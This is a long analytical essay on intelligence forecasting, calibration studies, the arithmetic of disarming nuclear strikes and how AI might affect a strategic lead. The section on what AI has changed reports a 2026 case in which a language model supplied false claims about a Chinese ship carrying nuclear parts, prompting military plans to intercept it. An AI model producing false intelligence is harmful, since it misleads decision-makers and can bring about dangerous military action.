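In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March. The inspectors it sent afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Some of the error came from considering one explanation at a time. Iraq was importing aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that this was plausible, but there was also evidence that the tubes were for ordinary rockets, as they turned out to be. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew most about centrifuges, had said so in a dissent. Friedman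 argues that analysts should have weighed centrifuges, rockets and other uses against one another instead of asking how likely it was that Iraq was building a bomb.

The sources were also poor. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories rested on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves, and he later admitted to lying. A Senate inquiry in 2004 found that analysts had built new judgements on older ones without carrying over the uncertainty, much as Stockfisch had seen the Pentagon's modellers do. The National Intelligence University adds that the estimate gave confidence levels without defining them, so readers could not tell how weak the evidence was.

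After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than intelligence agencies had suspected. That mistake later inclined analysts to believe in a weapons programme that did not exist. Saddam Hussein also wanted to leave the matter unclear so that Iran would not see how weak Iraq had become.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

The estimates of 1957 and 2002 both overstated what a rival had. An actor that believes it has a decisive advantage could instead underestimate its rivals, because it has to be sure that they have no hidden means of retaliation. No single observation can establish that they have none. Finding one hidden launcher would disprove it, but finding none might only mean that the search was poor.

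How much a failed search should reassure an actor depends on how likely the search was to find the target if it existed. Suppose the actor starts with an even chance that a rival has hidden launchers, and its search would find them 80% of the time if they existed. There is a 10% chance that they exist and the search misses them (0.5 × 0.2), and a 50% chance that there are none. If the search finds nothing, the chance that launchers exist is therefore 10 out of 60, or about 17%. If the search would find them only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 41%. To bring it down to 2%, the search would have to find them about 98% of the time.

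This arithmetic helps to explain why the failure to find weapons in Iraq changed so few minds. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles. An analyst who began 90% sure that Iraq had the weapons, and who thought it could hide them from 70% of searches, would still have been 86% sure. That reasoning was valid, but it started from a wrong estimate. An actor considering an attack on a nuclear power would need to be just as suspicious of hidden weapons, because missing a weapon that exists would be a worse mistake than suspecting one that doesn't.

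The actor would also have to estimate how well it could find its rival's hidden weapons, while the rival worked to make that search harder. Practising on launchers it had hidden itself would not show whether it could find weapons its searchers had not thought of. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons and aircraft, in addition to those for the missiles that had caused the crisis. Americans learned of these additional warheads thirty years later from Soviet veterans.

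Kent held that analysts with no evidence to support any odds should write only that something is "possible", so that readers make plans in case it happens. A means of retaliation that nobody has seen or ruled out is possible in this sense. An honest estimate may therefore include an item without a number, which cannot be combined with a figure such as 98% to give an overall probability. Directive 203 similarly requires analysts to state any assumption on which a judgement depends, explain what follows if it is false, and consider alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have grave results.

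### Two calibration studies with opposite results

One wrong estimate does not show that the analysts judged badly. As Friedman notes, a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may just have been unlucky. The usual remedy is to collect many judgements and check their calibration, meaning whether events judged 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked forecasts from real intelligence reports against what happened. They collected all 3,881 judgements that the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made between March 2005 and December 2011. The division's analysts gave numerical odds for their unconditional forecasts in internal versions of the reports, and outside specialists later determined the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes removed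 forecasts without numbers, those with unclear outcomes and a few others, which left 1,514.

The analysts put the odds on the correct side of 50% in 94% of these forecasts. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The stated odds differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. The best-fitting correction raised forecasts of 75% to 90%, and forecasts of 90% to certainty. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. They found no sign that the calibration was good because the topics were easy.

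Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. They came from more than forty countries, and in most groups over 90% of those invited took part. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about present facts, and some were forecasts.

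When these officials said that a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also scored each person by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Almost all of the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

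| | Mandel and Barnes (2014) | Friedman (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 15 Canadian intelligence analysts | 1,894 officials from over 40 countries |
| What they judged | 1,514 forecasts about their own regions | 63,130 answers on a wide range of topics |
| How they worked | Drafts, with review by managers and other experts | Quick individual answers to a survey |
| Main error | Underconfidence | Strong overconfidence |

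The conditions probably account for much of the difference. The Canadian analysts were specialists, usually with postgraduate degrees, who had to defend each forecast to a manager and knew that senior officials would read it. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability encouraged caution, and they found more underconfidence on the difficult and important questions. Friedman's officials had little at stake and no time for research, and he describes the results as a measure of intuition. Friedman also chose the questions for his officials, while the Canadians largely chose what to forecast and could use words like "could" or "might" when they did not want to commit themselves. Being able to avoid the hardest questions would make the Canadians look better calibrated.

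Both results could therefore be correct. A formal estimate of a rival's forces would resemble the Canadian reports more than the survey, which gives an actor some reason to trust it. But leaders also rely on intuition. Friedman's example is the George W. Bush administration, whose senior members assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after the invasion and made little systematic effort to check. The Canadian result also comes from 15 people in one office. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, a subject closer to hidden arsenals. Those judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

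In one of Friedman's experiments, officials tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Some estimated the probability that a statement was true, for instance that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others estimated the probability of its opposite. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. If this holds for military plans, advisers asked whether a strike would destroy every launcher will imply better odds of success than advisers asked whether it would miss any. A prudent leader would have separate groups answer each question and treat a total over 100% as a warning.

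Overconfidence can compound when a claim has several parts. If advisers give each of five independent statements a 90% chance of being true, but such statements are true only 57% of the time, as in Friedman's survey, the chance that all five are true is about 6%, not the 59% that follows from the advisers' estimates.

### Why a good record may not transfer

Good calibration is an average over many judgements, so it can hide failure on a rare type of question. If ten of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts had concerned hidden weapons and all ten had been wrong, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A government that trusted the office because of its record on elections and coups would have had no warning that its forecasts about hidden weapons were unreliable.

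Mandel and Barnes also left conditional judgements unscored. These have the form "if X happens, then Y is likely" and made up about 15% of the judgements they collected. A claim of decisive advantage is largely conditional, because it concerns what rivals could do if the actor attacked. Most such conditions never come about, so nobody finds out whether the judgement was right. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Applied to a disarming strike, the correction would turn an estimated 90% chance of success into a certainty.

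A record of rare judgements is also too short to tell a very good adviser from a merely good one. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will still get 20 independent judgements in a row right about 12% of the time, and no government has ever tested a forecast about a disarming strike on a major nuclear power by carrying one out. Past average accuracy is likely to overstate the reliability of the estimates that lead to action. An actor will probably attack only when its estimate is unusually favourable, and such estimates are more likely to contain errors in the actor's favour.

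Experience on routine questions still has some value. An office that tracks its accuracy, gives reasons and corrects its mistakes is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Training helps too. Friedman gave a random group of officials two minutes of reading on earlier groups' overconfidence, and they scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). But 91% of the improvement came from greater caution, so better-trained advisers would be less likely to tell a leader that victory was nearly certain.

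### What AI has changed

By late 2026 the clearest change is that analysts can search more material. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public and commercial data and answers questions about it. In a broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says that AI tools now sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Rivals and private firms have similar tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Chinese company whose published images detailed the American build-up before the war with Iran, including the passage of two aircraft carriers and the numbers and types of aircraft at three air bases. Such tools make some hidden facts easier to find, but they help much less with predicting Kent's runway extensions, which depend on decisions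 that a rival has yet to make.

The tools also introduce errors of their own. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command used a large language model to generate the report and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. According to *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026), a person produced the analysis but relied on false claims from the model. We can only guess whether an interception would have led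 to war, but the military did misread a rival. The mistake resembled the one about the aluminium tubes in Iraq, although in that case analysts misinterpreted equipment that existed.

More computing does not guarantee that a fact will reach the people who need it. In late February 2026 an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children, during a campaign in which the military reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. The people planning the strike lacked a relevant fact that another part of the organisation had.

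AI also makes deception easier. Frank Bradley, who heads American special operations forces, said in August 2026 that fakes made with simple AI tools were eroding leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). Convincing fakes make photographs and intercepted messages weaker evidence that a rival has nothing hidden. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the systems that inform nuclear decisions could instead give leaders false confidence in what they see.

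AI could also provide a second forecast. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief proposes giving a language model the same reports an analyst has, asking it how likely an event is, and comparing the answers. He tried a simple version with ChatGPT, which put the chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine at 30–50%. If the answers differed, the analyst would have good reason to look again, but agreement would prove less because the same false report could mislead both. A model can also answer thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known, provided its developers make sure it did not learn the answers in training. This would build a much longer calibration record than the Canadian analysts could, but the record would still include no disarming strikes.

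## The test case of a disarming nuclear strike

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. No state has ever attempted one. An actor that claims a decisive advantage over a nuclear power is claiming that it could succeed at such a strike, or something equivalent, on its first try.

### Why the claim comes down to this case

North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it. The two allies still can't make the Kim family do much against its will.

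James Fearon, who wrote *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the same country to explain what nuclear weapons changed in an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before 1945, a state that small needed a powerful ally to survive a determined great power, because its safety depended on its army and its army depended on its economy. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating the enemy's army first. Fearon compares the older kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

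A large lead in wealth or battlefield technology therefore doesn't let an actor impose its will on a nuclear state. Fearon expects that AI could help a country seize marginal territory that a nuclear rival did not care too much about. But a decisive advantage has to extend to what the rival cares about most, such as the survival of its government.

Fearon sees two ways of escaping this limit, a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, add a third, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Some writers expect AI to produce forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy grants that this is possible, but notes that sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear states. But Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a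 rival's leaders, and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's top five problems if one existed.

### The chance that nothing survives

If an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each of a rival's 200 nuclear targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that no target survives is *p*²⁰⁰. The last column of the table also includes a 5% chance that one mistaken assumption ruins the whole plan.

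| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 78% |
| 99.974% | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 95% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets would leave two survivors on average. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 3,900 per target. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is that low would take about 11,700 trials without a single failure.

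Real test programmes are far smaller. Bunn and Tsipis (1983) report in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* that the United States typically gave a new land-based missile between 25 and 30 flight tests, followed by five to ten a year. At ten a year, 11,700 tests would take more than a millennium. At their quoted price of more than $10 million per missile, they would cost over $110 billion. Thirty perfect flights would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

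An attacker could compensate for an imperfect weapon by attacking each target more than once. If the attempts are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, two give a 99% chance and four give 99.99%. But thirty successful flights support only the 90% figure. The higher figures also depend on assuming that whatever made the first attempt fail would not affect the later ones.

The attacker could also accept up to two surviving targets. A 99% chance of destroying each target would then give it a 68% chance of an acceptable result. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.6% per target, which about 730 trials without a failure would demonstrate. This standard is much easier to meet, but whether two survivors are acceptable is a political question. The calculation also treats all survivors as equally dangerous. The table counts a truck with one missile and a submarine as one target each,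 although Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

### One wrong assumption

The table's last column can never exceed 95%, because no improvement in the weapons removes the 5% chance that the plan rests on a shared error, such as a mistake about the rival's warning system or how many submarines it keeps at sea. If that chance were 2%, the attacker could reach a 95% overall chance of success, but it would need about a 99.985% chance of destroying each target.

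Shared errors can also favour the attacker, because the chance of total success is higher when failures overlap. The same is true of the five statements in a claim of decisive advantage. If each of 200 targets has a 1% chance of surviving, but only because one assumption might be wrong for all of them, the chance of destroying every target is 99%. Multiplying the 200 probabilities together gives 13%, so an advocate of a strike could fairly object that this method exaggerates the difficulty.

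But the whole strike then depends on one belief, and if that belief is false, the attacker faces retaliation from an intact arsenal. More tests and more weapons reduce the risk of scattered failures, such as a faulty engine in one missile, but not the risk of an error that affects the whole strike.

### Missiles that had never flown the route

In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system for its missiles. American planners feared a "window of vulnerability", in which Soviet missiles could destroy most of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis challenged this fear in *Scientific American*, and their method works for any claim of this kind.

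They began with the simple calculation behind the alarm, in which the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each silo. If every missile works, the strike destroys 86% of the silos. With a more plausible 75% reliability, it destroys 72%, close to the 70–75% that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff cited. They then asked how the result would change if the attacker were slightly wrong about one thing at a time.

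| What turns out worse than the attacker expected | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Accuracy, by 10% | 66% |
| Reliability, by 10% | 67% |
| Explosive power, by 25% | 66% |
| Strength of the silos, by 20% | 68% |
| Interference between the attacker's own warheads | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

Bunn and Tsipis conceded that everything going wrong at once was unlikely, but any two of the first four errors, combined with interference, brought the share of silos destroyed below 55%. They called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote such results to two significant figures. Realistically, one could say only that the strike would probably destroy between 50% and 90% of the silos.

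The uncertainties they chose reflected real gaps in testing. American test missiles flew from California to a lagoon in the Pacific where the weather is among the calmest in the world. In a war, missiles would fly other routes, and because the Earth's gravity varies from place to place, tests on one route cannot reveal the gravitational errors on another. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Engineers could adjust for the difference with a mathematical model, but the model might be wrong. Nobody had ever exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion or tested how hundreds of warheads would interfere with one another.

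Several of these errors would affect many missiles in the same way. If the gravity model is wrong for one missile, it is wrong for its neighbours, which follow nearly the same path. Bunn and Tsipis compare this to rolling a pair of dice. Two thousand rolls will average very close to the expected result, but a two or a twelve on a single roll would not be surprising. An attack gives "only a single trial" of an error common to all the missiles, so that error would not average out.

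They also noticed that a cautious defender assumes the enemy's missiles will work well, whereas a cautious attacker assumes its own will work poorly. The figures American officials published therefore described something close to the best outcome a Soviet planner could hope for, and a planner who took them as a forecast would have overrated his own missiles. An actor should be wary of treating its rivals' alarm as evidence of its own strength, since officials often sound alarmed because their job is to plan for the worst.

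Bunn and Tsipis did not expect their reassuring conclusion to last. Missile accuracy had been doubling about every seven years, and if it doubled again, the same attack would destroy more than 80% of the silos even after allowing for interference and bad luck. An error of 10% or 20% hardly matters when a weapon is twice as accurate as it needs to be. As in Lanchester's arithmetic, a wide margin can make up for ignorance, but only if it is a margin in the quantity that matters. Land-based missiles were only a quarter of America's strategic nuclear forces, and Bunn and Tsipis judged its submarines at sea invulnerable for the foreseeable future.

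Officials rarely judge such figures for themselves. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance that draws on interviews with many of the people who built it. Engineers who produce the accuracy figures have some doubts because they know how many judgements went into them. People committed to a rival technology, or opposed to the whole enterprise, have many more. People in between, such as managers and officers who use the figures but did not produce them, doubt them least. MacKenzie offered this as a rough pattern, not a measurement. If it holds, the people who brief a president on a disarming strike are likely to be more certain than the engineers whose work they describe.

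He also pointed out that a test is evidence about a war only if one accepts that the two are similar enough, and people can always dispute that. Supporters of bombers, for example, had a motive to stress how little a test flight to a Pacific lagoon resembled an attack on the Soviet Union, though this did not make them wrong.

### Better aim and better sensors

The technical trend that worried Bunn and Tsipis continued. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) ran a simple model of a nuclear exchange and concluded that the United States was on the verge of being able to disarm both Russia and China. "MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability. In the model, a surprise attack on Russian forces had a reasonable chance of success in peacetime, but not if those forces were already on alert.

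Lieber and Press argued that Russia's arsenal had sharply deteriorated, noting that it had 39% fewer long-range bombers, 58% fewer intercontinental missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had near its end. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, replied in *Open to question* (2006) that they had relied on questionable assumptions about the state of those forces. The dispute was about the condition of an existing arsenal that Washington and Moscow had counted for years under arms control treaties. If specialists could not agree on that input, the model's output deserved little confidence in either direction.

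Lieber and Press returned to the subject in 2017, and the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises their argument. States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, concealing them and having many of them. The chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017. The brief concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate even a large arsenal, using 200 silos as its example.

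At 90%, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos intact, so the claim must depend on aiming several warheads at each. Ludvik (2017), reviewing the study in *Article Review 88*, explains that in Lieber and Press's account some modern weapons will still break down but none will miss. Breakdowns are much closer to independent than aiming errors are, since a fault in one engine is little evidence of a fault in the next, while a mistaken gravity model pushes a whole group of missiles off course together. Better accuracy therefore removes part of the shared error that Bunn and Tsipis worried about, and makes additional warheads per silo more worthwhile. This is a strong argument for strikes against silos, whose positions are known.

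If the attacker has the wrong location for a concealed weapon, such as a mobile launcher, sending more warheads to the same place doesn't help. Lieber and Press argue that concealment is also becoming less effective. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, and since then satellites, drones and ground sensors have become much better at watching continuously and passing on what they detect. They also cite the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines, which at times covered every one on patrol.

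Ludvik accepts the direction of the trend but doubts how far it has gone. Governments keep the performance of modern submarines and the forces that hunt them so secret that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data. Their work shows how vulnerable submarines once were and might be again, but not how vulnerable they are now. For mobile launchers, their main evidence is a study of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to countries as big as Russia or China.

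Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to be able to protect their nuclear forces and weaker ones to struggle. Their evidence therefore supports a claim of superiority over a small nuclear state much better than a claim of superiority over all nuclear states, which a decisive advantage requires.

### China's uncertain deterrent

For decades China had a much smaller nuclear force than the United States or the Soviet Union. The smaller the arsenal, the lower the success rate an attacker needs against each target to destroy them all. With 20 targets, a 99% chance of destroying each one gives an 82% chance that none survives. An attacker facing 200 targets would need a 99.9% chance for each to get the same odds.

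Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, has studied how such a force could deter anyone. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) attributes deterrence to "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the other side can't be confident a disarming strike would succeed completely. The defender doesn't have to be sure of retaliating, but Wu adds that the attacker's uncertainty has to be high enough.

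Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In the model, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

This result is awkward for both sides of the argument. If the model is right, an American planner in 2000 could have calculated fairly good odds of disarming China, so nuclear states do not always have a secure means of retaliation. Yet Washington did not behave as if it could dictate to Beijing. Either the United States held a great advantage that it did not recognise or would not use, or a modest chance of losing a few cities was enough to cancel it. We can't tell from the model which is true, because a simplified exchange model is subject to all the errors that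 Bunn and Tsipis listed, and nobody has checked its results against a war.

China's example also shows how an advantage can shrink. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, says China has hundreds of missiles. An American estimate based on the arsenal of 2010 would now be badly out of date.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

AI might improve every part of a disarming strike. Winter-Levy thinks finding mobile launchers is in many ways a natural use of AI, since governments collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. AI could also combine faint signals from many kinds of sensors to track submarines, or help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. He and Lalwani still conclude that an attacker probably could not achieve the near-certainty it would need.

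Their central argument is that an attacker can't fully rehearse a disarming strike. It can't try out a strike on every submarine, launcher and silo at once. It also can't test an attack on a rival's command network, because the trial might look like the start of a real strike. It would have to practise on a copy, based on what it knew of some of the world's most closely guarded systems. Hidden access to the real network would help, but keeping it for long risks discovery.

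Even a perfect attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may order the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. An attacker would have to know what orders the letter contained, or whether such a system was switched on. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are more likely to give the attacker some extra time than to prevent retaliation on their own.

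Complex systems sometimes work the first time they are used. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete weapon of that design, and it worked as its designers expected. But they could check the relevant physics in a laboratory, and no adversary was trying to stop the reaction. The success of a disarming strike depends on what the rival has hidden and on what it would do in the minutes before impact.

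The rehearsal argument also needs a qualification, because parts of the task can be practised on the real target. An actor that believes it can follow 200 mobile launchers can predict each day where each one will be and check the predictions against another source. In 59 days it would have 11,800 trials, more than the number that seemed impossible for missile flights. If every prediction were right, that would be strong evidence that it could follow those launchers in peacetime. The trials would not be independent, because they would involve the same launchers and the same software, and they could not reveal a launcher that no source had ever seen. The drivers would also be following peacetime routines, and might go somewhere else during a crisis.

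A rival can also plant errors in the software that distinguishes warheads from decoys. That software has to learn from data, much of which comes from watching the rival's own missile tests. Winter-Levy points out that a country that expects to be observed can alter its tests to mislead the algorithms. The resulting error would affect every interceptor that used the software.

### Countermeasures

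Fearon thinks rivals will find ways to preserve mutual vulnerability. His argument covers superintelligence, and he asks what it still could not do. He says that if we imagine any ability the laws of physics permit, there is no policy left to discuss.

One of his limits is randomness. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an enemy cannot know the choice before the toss, however good its intelligence. A country can choose where to move its launchers in the same way. An attacker then has only until a launcher moves again to find and strike it.

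A disarming strike is also hard to predict because it involves thousands of uncertain steps, carried out by hardware, software and people, and nobody can test the whole strike in advance. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. This is a stronger claim than that the chance is low. AI may well produce better simulations, he writes, but without real cases to compare them with, it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or "highly misleading".

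Fearon then lists what a worried state can do. It can build decoys, isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It can find nuclear delivery methods that missile defences do not cover, as Russia has with Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo it developed partly because of American missile defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States and Russia could keep theirs in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, a suggestion Fearon credits to a colleague, Andrew Lim. Lalwani adds cheaper measures for mobile launchers, such as covering roads with netting, and Winter-Levy mentions driving them faster.

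Many of these steps need no advanced AI, so a state that has lost the AI race can still take them. Small gains in concealment can also greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. If a rival surrounds its 200 launchers with decoys, and the attacker's software has a 1% chance of mistaking each real launcher for a decoy, the chance of destroying every launcher falls to 13%, even if the attacker hits everything it aims at.

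Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger version of the argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a book Fearon cites with approval. Geist holds that combining sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer, because the information is incomplete and the number of possibilities grows too fast. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Results about what computers cannot do usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and finding a rival's few badly hidden launchers may not be a hard case. The argument is more persuasive when a rival deliberately makes the problem harder by adding decoys until the attacker's computers can't keep up.

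It is uncertain whether a particular rival will adapt in time. Winter-Levy gives the example of the Soviet Union, which was slow to protect its submarines from American tracking, though that tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Fearon also says that the speed and effectiveness of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. To count on a slow opponent, an attacker would have to know which precautions the opponent had taken, including any secret ones.

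Fearon also points out that AI-driven hacking would cause problems for the attacker as well as the defender. Armed forces that can't be sure whether an enemy is inside their systems have less reason to trust any complicated operation, especially one as complicated as a disarming strike.

### The case for a strike that works

Govind Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike technically feasible, leaving aside whether any government would order one. He thinks the necessary technologies are known but currently too expensive or slow to build on the required scale. AI that automates most of the research and engineering could cut their cost by orders of magnitude.

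He has three answers to the arithmetic. The first is that the number of difficult targets may be small. In peacetime most of a country's nuclear weapons are in known, fixed places, and the exceptions are a handful of submarines at sea. Of the 200 targets in the example, the attacker might be able to hit about 190 with overwhelming force and have to find only about ten. If it were certain to destroy the 190, it would need a 99.5% chance against each of the other ten to have a 95% chance of total success. That is still a very demanding standard for finding submarines, but it is well below the 99.974% needed if all 200 targets were equally difficult.

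His second answer is missile defence, which he thinks makes the scheme viable. If a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets and every survivor launches one warhead, a defence that stops 97.4% of warheads raises the chance of escaping all damage to 95%, though neither the strike nor the defence is 99.97% reliable.

Existing defences fall far short of this. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with 55% accuracy, which would stop about 24 warheads if each were aimed at a different one. He expects AI to let a superpower afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and perhaps 100,000 in space. Yet if one submarine with 200 warheads survived the strike, even a defence that stopped 97.4% of warheads would let about five through on average, and would have about a 0.5% chance of stopping them all. The strike and the defence could also share an error,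 for instance if the attacker had misjudged the same decoys in both.

Pimpale's third answer is the most serious challenge to Fearon. A rival can develop countermeasures, but an attacker with much better AI can counter them faster than the rival can adapt. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to reach this position.

Winter-Levy accepts the logic. He says that if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adjust, dangerous windows of vulnerability will open. He is most concerned about improvements that rivals cannot see. Rivals would notice satellites and interceptors, which take years to build, but an AI that suddenly extracted much more from intelligence a country already collected might give no outward sign. The rival would then have little reason to build decoys or send more submarines to sea. Lalwani says that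 a very fast advance could change the whole calculation about nuclear deterrence, and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely.

A hidden improvement in analysis is also the kind of advantage that an actor could test most thoroughly in peacetime, by checking its predictions daily while the rival changed nothing. The actor would then have better grounds for confidence than any Cold War planner did. But if Pimpale is right that the scheme needs missile defences, the actor would have to build them in plain sight. The improvement in analysis might last, but the construction would warn the rival, and Pimpale concedes that defenders can dig tunnels and make decoys relatively quickly.

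Rapid technological progress also makes it harder for an attacker to know whether a strike would succeed. If the window for a strike closes in two years, the attacker has at most two years to test new sensors and interceptors and train people to use them together. Winter-Levy expects this work to lag behind the technology, particularly when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. The faster the progress, the less experience the attacker will have with its weapons when it has to decide whether they are good enough, and the more it will have to rely on a forecast of success from an AI system as new and untried as the weapons.

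## What measurements of AI reveal about a strategic lead

Pimpale's case for a disarming strike assumes that the attacker has a sufficient lead in AI. Several research groups score the leading models on the same tasks, so an actor could try to estimate its lead from published results. Inferring power over a rival from those scores takes several steps, and the later steps rest mostly on guesses.

| Step | What someone can measure | What remains a guess |
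|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How published models do on a fixed set of tasks | How they would do on work that an enemy is trying to disrupt |
| Gap in months | When a leading model first reached the trailing model's score | What the same number of months would mean if progress sped up |
| Unreleased models | The actor's own | The rival's |
| Conversion into wealth or weapons | Past spending, output and adoption | How fast much better AI would become income or working weapons |
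| Effect in a contest | Results of exercises and smaller wars | What the rival would do |

### The gap in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can grade. Researchers often combine many benchmarks into one index, then express the gap between two models as time. They look up when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score and count the months.

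Most published figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which their developers keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the figures also give a rough idea of the distance between the two countries. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares scores on 17 benchmarks. The most recent estimate comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

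| Estimate | What the tests cover | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
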